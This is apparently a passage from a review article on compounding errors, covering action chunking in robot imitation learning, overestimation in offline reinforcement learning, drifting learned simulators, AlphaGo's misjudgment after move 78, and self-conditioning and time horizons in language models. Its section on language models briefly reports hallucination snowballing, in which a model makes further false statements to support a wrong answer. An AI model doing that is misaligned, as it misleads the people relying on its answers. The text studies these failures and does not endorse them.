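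They tested this on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task for a robot arm. To exclude other explanations, they used a trained network as the expert, one that had no memory and always chose the same action in the same state. Both the expert and the policies that learned from it received the full state of the simulator. With 50 or 100 demonstrations, carrying out several actions per observation raised the success rate sharply, until the sequences became too long. Training a policy to predict many actions but carrying out only the first helped much less.

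The benefit of chunking, or committing to several actions at a time, depends on the machine. Policies for robot arms often output a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. The arm and controller together are open-loop stable, meaning that small errors shrink without correction from the policy. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking made its performance far worse. Adding noise to the expert's commands helped on HalfCheetah about as much as methods that collect new expert data over several rounds.

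### Experts who remember what they were doing

A different explanation for why chunking works is that human experts use memory. For example, a person guiding a robot arm might pause for ten steps to check its grip, then continue. A policy that receives only the last two camera images can't determine how long it has been waiting, so it may move too early or wait until time runs out. If the whole pause fits into one chunk, the policy can reproduce it without tracking the time.

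In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared this explanation with compounding error on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg onto a table, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, fitting a gear onto a shaft, and operating kitchen fixtures. Their policies received two recent observations, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before observing again.

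When people gave the demonstrations, medium-length chunks worked best on all four tasks. When the demonstrations came from an expert without memory (a script or a trained network), the best policies took a new observation after every action or nearly so, and longer chunks mostly lowered the success rate. People and scripts also differ in other ways, so the most informative test is one from the table-leg task, in which the researchers changed the scripted expert. They gave it a hidden plan, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts at alignment, and medium-length chunks were best again.

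The failures also looked different from gradual drift. Policies with short chunks often lined up the table leg repeatedly without picking it up or inserting it. Each movement was one the expert had made at that point, but the policies kept repeating it when the expert would have stopped.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly, also on the table-leg task. If compounding error were the main reason to use long chunks, reducing it should have made short chunks the best choice.

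The first test varied the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000, because more data usually covers more of the states that a policy's own errors lead to. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, chunks of four actions worked best, as expected from Zhang and colleagues' explanation. With 200 or more, this advantage disappeared, and adding more data shifted the results only slightly further towards short chunks.

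In another test, a person marked where failed runs had started to go wrong. The scripted expert took over from those points, and the researchers added 40 of these corrections to the training data in each of three rounds. The results for the expert without memory shifted slightly in favour of short chunks, which had already worked best, while those for the expert with memory didn't noticeably change. The corrections mainly fixed failures such as missed insertions. The endless realignment continued, presumably because the corrections came from an expert with the same habits.

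Adding noise to the expert's commands improved some success rates but didn't clearly give shorter chunks an advantage. Zeng and colleagues don't treat this as a clean test, because the noise also made the expert's intentions harder to infer.

If missing memory is the problem, longer input histories should help, and they did. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best chunk length fell from 6 actions to 1 or 2 when the policy received 16 or 20 recent observations instead of 2. The same happened with a real two-armed robot on two tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight plastic bag. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts each.

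| Observations received | Pill, chunks of 2 | Pill, chunks of 4 | Pill, chunks of 8 | Slip, chunks of 2 | Slip, chunks of 4 | Slip, chunks of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With eight observations, the robot did best when it looked again after every two actions. It beat the best policy with two observations by only three successes in 20 for the pill and one for the slip, which could easily be chance. The reversal of the pattern across chunk lengths is more convincing because it appears in both tasks and in the simulations. Longer histories also expose the policy to more kinds of unfamiliar input, and they lowered success rates considerably on one version of the block-pushing task.

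### How much of the benefit comes from less compounding?

Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from those on Tool Hang. First, Zhang and colleagues used at most 100 demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues also found that chunks helped with a memoryless expert when they used that few. Second, the Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have made the demonstrations look as if they came from an expert with memory, although nobody has tested this.

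Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found a role for both explanations. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy can reproduce a pause and reacts to a state from before the latest errors built up, but it doesn't make fewer decisions. The comparison therefore shows whether chunking helps because it makes fewer decisions.

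For a class of smooth machines, Lazzati and colleagues proved that errors over T steps can grow in proportion to 2^T when a policy uses the current state. If the policy instead acts in chunks of k actions or on observations delayed by k steps, and still predicts the expert's actions accurately, errors grow at most in proportion to (k + 1)^(T/k). For 20 steps and k = 10, the first factor is about a million and the second is 121. Chunks and delays have the same limit because both rely on older observations, which have had less time to drift away from the training data.

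The experiments agree only in part. The table shows success rates on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on Tool Hang, this time with human demonstrations.

| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| New observation for every action | 69% | 28% |
| Chunks | 89% | 75% |
| Fixed delay | 94% | 52% |
| Random delay at each step | 94% | 72% |

A fixed delay matched chunking on Libero-90 but not on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues think that a chunked policy also gains from learning to predict the same action from observations of many different ages, much as a group of models is often more reliable than one. A random delay uses all of these predictions, and it nearly matched chunking on Tool Hang. It did as well as chunking or better on three tasks with a real arm, again with 50 demonstrations each.

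On the Libero tasks, how much chunking helped had little correlation with how much the experts seemed to rely on memory. On several tasks, a policy using the current observation predicted the expert's actions about as well as one using a delayed observation, yet chunking still raised the success rate substantially. Memory therefore can't fully explain the benefit of chunking, at least with 50 demonstrations.

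The two explanations can also apply to the same failure. In one Libero task, the expert paused at a drawer's handle before pulling it open. The policy without a delay predicted the expert's actions much less accurately at that moment. In its own runs, it left the demonstrated path at the same point and ended up in unfamiliar states. The missing memory caused the first mistake, which then led to more.

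For robot arms that follow position targets and learn from a few hundred human demonstrations, the evidence favours memory as the main reason long chunks work. With 50 to 100 demonstrations, compounding error probably matters a good deal too. But Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce compounding error on only one task, and the best chunk length is an indirect measure of it. Their corrections could prevent some cascades and raise the success rate without changing which length was best.

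The exponential lower bounds concern the worst case, so none of this contradicts them. The robot experiments measured success rates or rewards, not how fast a deviation grew from step to step, so it remains unclear how often real robots come close to that worst case.

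## How reinforcement learning can steer toward its own errors

Small errors carry a cloned policy into unfamiliar states by accident. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards instead of an expert's actions, and training favours the actions expected to bring the most reward. If the system overestimates the reward from an untried action, it may choose that action because of the error. It can then steer toward the states where its estimates are worst. The error may be in its estimates of future reward, or in a simulator that it has learned from data and uses for planning.

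### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the lane-keeping car receives a reward at every step, such as 1 inside its lane and 0 outside. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated total of future rewards if the car takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

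Q-learning, a standard method, learns these values from single steps. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The method moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′. The target therefore depends on other estimates, which may themselves be wrong. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, describes how the maximum picks out the estimates that are too optimistic and how later updates spread them to other states.

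For example, suppose the car could take any of ten untried actions, all with a true value of 0. The network has no data on them, so its estimates vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Jensen's inequality to show more generally that even if the errors average zero, the expected maximum of the estimates is never below the true maximum.

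Now suppose that every state is like this, all rewards are 0, and the noise is fresh at each update. The first update gives a value of 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 instead of 0. The second starts from values that are already 1.52 too high and gives 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54) = 3.03. The overestimate reaches about 15 after 10 updates and 97 after 100, and approaches a limit of 0.99 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.99), or about 152.

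Overestimates lead the policy to choose the wrong action only when some actions are overrated more than others. This can happen because estimates for recorded actions are usually much more accurate than estimates for untried ones. Suppose the car also has a recorded action with a true value of 1, which the network estimates exactly. In 82% of cases, at least one of the ten worthless actions will have an estimate above 1, and the policy will choose a worthless action instead.

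The error can be worse than this in a real network, which tends to give similar actions similar values. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes the resulting loop. Overrating an untried action raises the target for a recorded action, and raising the recorded action's value can raise the untried action's value again. If each increase of 1 in the recorded action's value raised the untried action's value by 1.05, every update would multiply the overestimate by about 1.04, and it would grow without limit.

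With continuous commands, the highest estimate also tends to be far from the data. If the recordings contain steering angles between −10 and 10 degrees, the network can estimate the value of 3.5 degrees from recorded angles on both sides. For 30 degrees, it has recorded angles on only one side, and if the estimates slope upwards at the edge of the data, they may keep rising up to the maximum steering angle. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that recorded actions had an average size of 60–80% of the maximum, while the actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the limit of the allowed range.

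### Learning from a fixed record

A system that learns while acting can correct many of these errors. If the car overestimates the reward for a sharp turn, it tries the turn, receives little reward, and lowers its estimate. This practice can also teach it to recover from its mistakes. But in offline reinforcement learning, the system learns from a fixed record, so it never observes the reward for an action missing from that record.

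In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error and showed how severe it could be. They tested a common algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In this algorithm, one network estimates the values of actions and another learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates.

In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm learned from the same data at the same time, but only the first controlled the robot and so collected the data. The second performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the first stayed stable. Each copy began with its own policy, and the data showed only what happened when the robot followed the first copy's policy.

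Fujimoto and colleagues then trained the algorithm on a million steps from an expert. It soon switched to actions the expert had never taken, because it overrated them, and failed to learn the task. Behavior cloning aims for the expert's recorded actions, so data that works well for cloning can still mislead an optimiser. Even with a million varied steps, collected by adding strong random noise to the actions, the estimates were unstable and performance suffered.

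*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) found the same pattern with expert data for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner. The robot's actual returns were negative, but its estimated values were so high that even their logarithms were large. Adding more samples didn't close the gap.

### Pessimism and what it costs

The usual remedy is pessimism: keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or lowering the value estimates for unfamiliar ones. Fujimoto and colleagues did both. They trained a network to propose actions like those in the record, allowed small adjustments, and chose the proposal with the highest estimated value. They used two value networks and gave more weight to the lower estimate when updating values. They proved that a simple version of the method does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in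 the record, if the problem has finitely many states and no randomness.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* argues that a policy only has to avoid actions that the data doesn't support, and needn't match how often each action occurs in the data. This matters if the data contains many poor actions and a few good ones.

Other methods estimate how uncertain each value is by training several networks from different random starting points, whose estimates usually differ more where there is little data. In the example with ten untried actions, subtracting twice the standard deviation from each estimate reduces the chance that any of them beats the recorded action from 82% to about 1%. But if another untried action were really worth 2, twice as much as the recorded one, its estimate would beat the recorded action's in 84% of cases without the penalty and only 16%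 with it.

Pessimism was still the dominant approach in 2026. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, much as the early work did, that estimates are less certain for unfamiliar actions and that their errors accumulate over repeated updates. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that pessimism is always necessary.

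Ni and colleagues start with a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data covers only one, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic policy never plays the other, even if it pays out 99% of the time. They instead train a policy on many models that fit the data but differ on how often the other machine pays out. The policy learns to try the unknown machine briefly and then stay with whichever pays better. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

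A bad pull on a slot machine does little harm, so this example favours trying things out. Pessimism is easier to justify when one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, and Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring penalties for safety-critical uses.

### Simulators that run on their own predictions

For harder tasks, Ni and colleagues train their policy in a learned simulator, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Long simulated runs can reduce overestimation, because a value estimate used after H steps is multiplied by γᴴ, which shrinks as H grows. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, a perfect simulator would reduce the final overestimate from 152 with one step to about 15 with ten steps, and to less than 1 with 100.

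Learned simulators are imperfect, though, so self-induced shift can occur inside them. A simulator's first prediction is slightly wrong, and it makes the second from that wrong state. After enough steps, it may be predicting from states no real robot could reach, such as one with its feet below the floor.

A planner can turn this drift into a bad decision. It tries many action sequences in the simulator and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick sequences whose reward the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true value of 0, and the predictions are off by a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest prediction will appear to be worth about 3.2. If drift over a longer run raises the standard deviation to 10, that plan will appear to be worth about 32. Searching more plans makes this worse, because it raises the chance of finding one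 with a large overestimate.

Ni and colleagues found that a small change to the network, *layer normalisation*, greatly reduced the drift. It rescales the numbers inside a layer so that their overall size stays the same. Their simulator predicts how much the state changes at each step. With normalisation, that predicted change can't exceed some constant c, so after H steps the predicted state is at most cH from where it started, though it can still be wrong. Without normalisation, the predicted change can grow with the state, and the drift can then grow exponentially.

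To measure the effect, the researchers trained simulators on six datasets of simulated robots and tested each on three sets of recorded runs, for a total of 18 setups. Each simulator received the true first state and the recorded actions, but after the first step it worked from its own predicted states. They let each run continue to its end unless the numbers became too large for the computer to store.

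| Result in 18 setups | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case errors exploded (95th percentile) | 16 | 0 |
| Median errors exploded | 12 | 0 |

Without normalisation, the predicted states in one HalfCheetah setup began to diverge after only about ten steps. The predicted rewards, which a planner would use to compare plans, also went wrong. Errors tended to explode sooner when the training data covered a narrower range of behaviour. Simulators trained on random actions stayed stable when tested on random actions, but their errors exploded when the test actions were recorded from more skilled policies.

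Because these tests replayed recorded actions, they show how far a simulator drifts when no policy is exploiting its errors. A policy that maximises predicted reward chooses its own actions and may find worse errors. To guard against this, Ni and colleagues also used 100 simulators and stopped a practice run once the simulators' predictions differed more than they ever had on the recorded data. Most practice runs were still long, often lasting 64 to 512 steps.

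Stopping runs much earlier made performance worse. With a strict threshold that limited runs to roughly 1–10 steps, the policy scored almost zero on 16 datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Its value estimates were far too high, which is consistent with the method relying on them too soon.

The next table compares average scores with those of the best pessimistic method that also uses a learned simulator.

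| Tasks | Ni and colleagues | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The method without pessimism had the best result on 7 of the 33 datasets and did relatively well when the recorded behaviour was poor, which is consistent with the slot-machine example. It did worse when the data covered only a narrow range of decent behaviour. Adding a penalty for uncertainty raised its score on one Hopper dataset from 54 to 106, but penalties made the maze results much worse. So pessimism isn't the only way to control overestimation, but these results don't give a general reason to abandon it. They also depend on settings that the researchers tuned by testing policies in the real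 environment, which is usual on these benchmarks but impossible for someone who has only a fixed record.

### AlphaGo after move 78

A game of Go shows what a wrong value estimate can do during play. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, combined a search through possible continuations with a value network that estimated its chance of winning from a position. In March 2016, it won the first three games of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

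In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's own account of the match, Hassabis (2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Lee then played an unexpected move, number 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

The value network's estimate was still around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87, according to messages by Hassabis quoted in NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo therefore played moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 while its estimate was much too high. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player who had commented on the match, concluded that Lee's move didn't work. If he was right, AlphaGo lost a defensible position by misjudging it.

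Several of AlphaGo's later moves were threats that Lee could easily answer. SmartGo's *wishful thinking*, an analysis by a Go programmer outside DeepMind, offers an explanation. AlphaGo's search played out many simulated games, and in some of them the opponent failed to answer such a threat, so the search gave it a small chance of success even though playing it made the position worse. When every sound move seems to lose, a search that maximises the chance of winning is likely to choose a move whose chances it overestimates.

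AlphaGo was probably losing by then, so these moves are better evidence of how its search picked them than of why it lost. Lee's move also helped create the unfamiliar position, so AlphaGo did not cause the whole episode itself. Strange moves don't prove that the program's estimate was bad. In the fifth game, for example, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, and Fan, in *Challenge Match*, checked the program's data to see whether it had blundered again. Its estimated chance of winning had barely changed, and it won the game.

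According to beSUCCESS, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, said after the fourth game that self-play made it hard to predict where "holes in its knowledge" would occur. AlphaGo had learned largely by playing against itself, and positions that neither side tends to reach are rare in such training. Hsu (2020), summarising a later interview with Silver, writes that these holes appeared in about one game in five and that DeepMind developed AlphaZero, a successor, partly to remove them. Silver explains in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* that his remedy was more reinforcement learning, so that the system could correct its own errors.

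More training may well have fixed this particular mistake. According to a second-hand forum report, wineandgolover's *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, DeepMind's Aja Huang said in a June 2016 talk that AlphaGo now found the right reply. But strong Go programs still had blind spots. Marcus reports in *David beats Go-liath* that almost seven years after Lee's match, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games.

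## How language models build on their own mistakes

A language model writes text one *token* (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. At each step, the model receives all the text so far, its *context*, and gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. The context is therefore the state, and the model is the policy. A language model usually can't delete a wrong word, whereas a car that drifts can steer back to the middle of its lane. The model can only write a correction after the mistake, which stays in the context.

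The same thing happens on a larger scale in a conversation or a long task. The model's earlier answers usually stay in the context, so a wrong answer at one turn is part of the input at every later turn.

### Training on other people's text

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in text that people wrote. During this training it always receives the writer's previous tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. This is behavior cloning, with the writer as the expert. In use, the model receives its own previous tokens. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, because training never exposes the model to its own mistakes. The same mismatch causes the failure in Kääriäinen's 2006 example, where one slip puts a program out of step with an alternating sequence.

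Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy in 2015, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. During this training, the model writes whole passages and receives rewards for good ones, so it practices continuing from its own text.

Exposure bias alone doesn't determine how much damage a mistake does. People sometimes correct their own mistakes in writing, so the training data contains some examples of recovery. It also contains many texts in which one false statement follows another. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described *hallucination snowballing*, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then makes further false statements to support it.

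### The argument that long answers must fail

AI researcher Yann LeCun made the best-known pessimistic argument in a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it. LeCun assumed that each token is right with probability p, regardless of earlier tokens, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance that t tokens are all right is then p^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows, even if p is only slightly below 1.

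Setting p^t equal to one half gives the length that a model completes half the time, t = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps completed half the time | Chance of 1,000 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 90% |

Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula also gives reason for optimism. When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising p from 99% to 99.5%, which looks like a tiny gain on a short test, extends the length from 69 steps to 138.

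The argument assumes that accuracy is constant and that the model doesn't correct itself. If a single mistake ruins the task, nothing the model does afterwards can change its success rate. Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes therefore matters only if the model could still repair the first one, or if each further mistake does extra harm.

The formula can also seem to explain failures that have another cause. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why small models fail on puzzles with long solutions. One of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, where moving a stack of N disks from one peg to another takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. The paper's best model solved it with one disk and failed with two or more. But two disks take only three moves, and a model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve that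 puzzle in 97% of attempts. The model had probably not learned to solve the larger puzzles at all.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant on a task with very easy steps. Each model received a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from outside the context. In the main experiment, the models had to give the total without writing out any working.

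Five of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time, and the two smallest did worse. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to fail that often, but it was nearly perfect on the first turn. The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They struggled mainly to keep track of the total while doing both.

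The researchers also measured accuracy at each turn, counting only new mistakes. For example, suppose the true total is 12 but the model answers 13. If the next number is −4 and the model answers 9, that turn counts as correct, because the model subtracted 4 properly from its own wrong total. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

The drop in accuracy had two plausible causes. The context gets longer with every turn, and models often do worse with long contexts. The context also fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

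Even when the history was fully correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. But accuracy fell further the more wrong answers the history contained, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

Replacing the answers shows that earlier mistakes cause later ones. In an ordinary run, mistakes might cluster because some runs contain harder sums. The researchers controlled how many answers were wrong and kept the task and its length the same, so the wrong answers must have caused the extra mistakes. But inserted errors may differ from the ones a model makes by itself, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the decline in an ordinary run comes from self-conditioning.

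Larger model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier wrong answers. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a long list of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps when the earlier answers are correct but not when they are wrong.

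If wrong answers in the context cause more errors, removing them should help. The researchers tried this with Google's Gemma3-12B by keeping only the most recent turns. The model stayed accurate for longer, and shorter histories worked better. Older turns are easy to drop here because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new word. This approach wouldn't work for a task that needs a detail from 50 turns ago.

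Telling the models to recheck the previous total at every turn helped less. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

### Models that reason before they answer

The effect disappeared in *thinking models*, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before each answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct.

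Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so it may weaken models' tendency to continue the context in the most likely way. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn separately. The models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in the reasoning the researchers inspected.

Ordinary Gemma3 models, which lack this training, still lost accuracy when the history contained errors, even when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. But that test isn't a clean comparison, because the history had to include artificial reasoning as well as artificial answers.

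Some independent evidence suggests that the training matters. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Some models practised single operations, while others practised sequences of operations and were rewarded only if the final result was right. Practising single operations often made models more accurate on those operations but did little for their accuracy on sequences.

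If p were the same in both settings, greater accuracy on single steps should have made the model much more accurate on long sequences. A likely reason it didn't is that the single-step exercises always began from a correct list, while in a sequence the model works from the list it has produced itself. He and colleagues also trained models to imitate worked solutions. Those models did well on problems of the lengths they had practised but much worse on longer ones, where models trained with reinforcement learning did better.

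Thinking also lets a model carry out far more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words models could be given at once and still add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six. With thinking, GPT-5 handled 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. A model that never corrects itself would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps to succeed 80% of the time over 2,176 steps.

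### From sums to web searches

A running total is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs that other researchers had annotated, taken from three more realistic benchmarks. They looked for runs in which the model's earlier errors seemed to lead to later ones.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures that resembled self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions that require web searches and other tools | about 20% |
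| WebShop | Finding a product in a simulated online shop | about 33% |
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text-based simulation | about 48% |

In one WebShop run, the model kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages measure how often the pattern appears in failed runs, not in all runs, and they depend on how people interpreted the records. They are much weaker evidence of cause than the experiment with sums because the researchers didn't alter any histories here. A model may have repeated a bad search because it couldn't generate a better one.

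### When thinking doesn't help

Later work found that thinking doesn't protect a model from every kind of earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, each with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check these drafts before writing a new solution. The table shows how often five of the models solved problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition.

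| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

The two strongest models lost only a few points, and these results come from just 13 problems. On another competition, GPT-5 scored 77% whether it saw no draft or two wrong ones. The smaller models had large drops on most of the eight sets of tasks, including science questions and code.

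Wrong answers therefore did not affect Qwen3 models in the running-total experiment, but made them perform much worse in the experiment with drafts. This is probably because an old wrong total contains no information about how to look up and add the next number, while a wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, so it contains steps the model can reuse.

Cheng and colleagues found signs of this reuse in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. After reading a wrong draft, the models produced calculations that were closer in structure to the draft than those they produced from scratch. Most scores stayed well below normal even when the researchers told the model that the draft was wrong. In runs where the model had correctly rejected the draft on its own, the two Nemotron models recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than normal.

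Most of the drafts came from a few strong open models rather than the model under test. But in a separate experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, and its accuracy gradually fell. When the researchers instead took the most common answer from many independent attempts, accuracy rose steadily.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect in seven open models on multiple-choice science questions. The researchers chose the earlier wrong answers at random, so these weren't necessarily mistakes the models were already inclined to make. The models still tended to repeat them, and did so more often as the mistakes accumulated. They also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, even wrong ones. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models that use software tools can become more likely to repeat a command after it fails.

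A drop in accuracy after an inserted error doesn't prove that a model has reasoned its way from one mistake to the next. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) altered worked solutions to common-sense questions and had a model answer from them. A wrong final step, which contained the answer, cut accuracy from 82% to 29%, but a wrong step just before it made no difference. The model had apparently copied the stated answer without following the faulty reasoning.

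### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

Results from longer tasks don't fit the prediction that language models must fail on them. The research organisation METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by that time rather than by the number of steps. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it is likely to succeed half the time.

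In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose a 27-hour task requires a model to get one step right every minute, or 1,620 steps in total. To succeed half the time, a model that never repaired its mistakes could make no more than about one error per 2,300 steps on average.

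Longer time horizons alone don't refute the formula, because a higher p would also produce them. But the 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Failed attempts are normal in such work, and a model can make dozens of mistakes and still pass if the finished program works. The assumption that models don't correct themselves is therefore the one that has most clearly proved wrong.

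The assumption of a constant, independent error rate doesn't fit these tasks either. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would succeed on only about one task in 64. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore depended on which task it had rather than on random slips during an attempt.

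Length also matters less than the formula implies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. If the chance of a fatal error per minute were constant, a model that completed 95% of the two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of the 30-minute ones. But above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

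The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks. But the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, while ordinary work is often messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the estimated lengths were 33 times those of the tasks the models handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

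This difference is probably related to self-correction. A failed test can expose a mistake in a program while there is still time to fix it. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, reports that without such outside feedback, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). METR's November update also included work that depends more on judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

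## What happens after a software agent's first mistake

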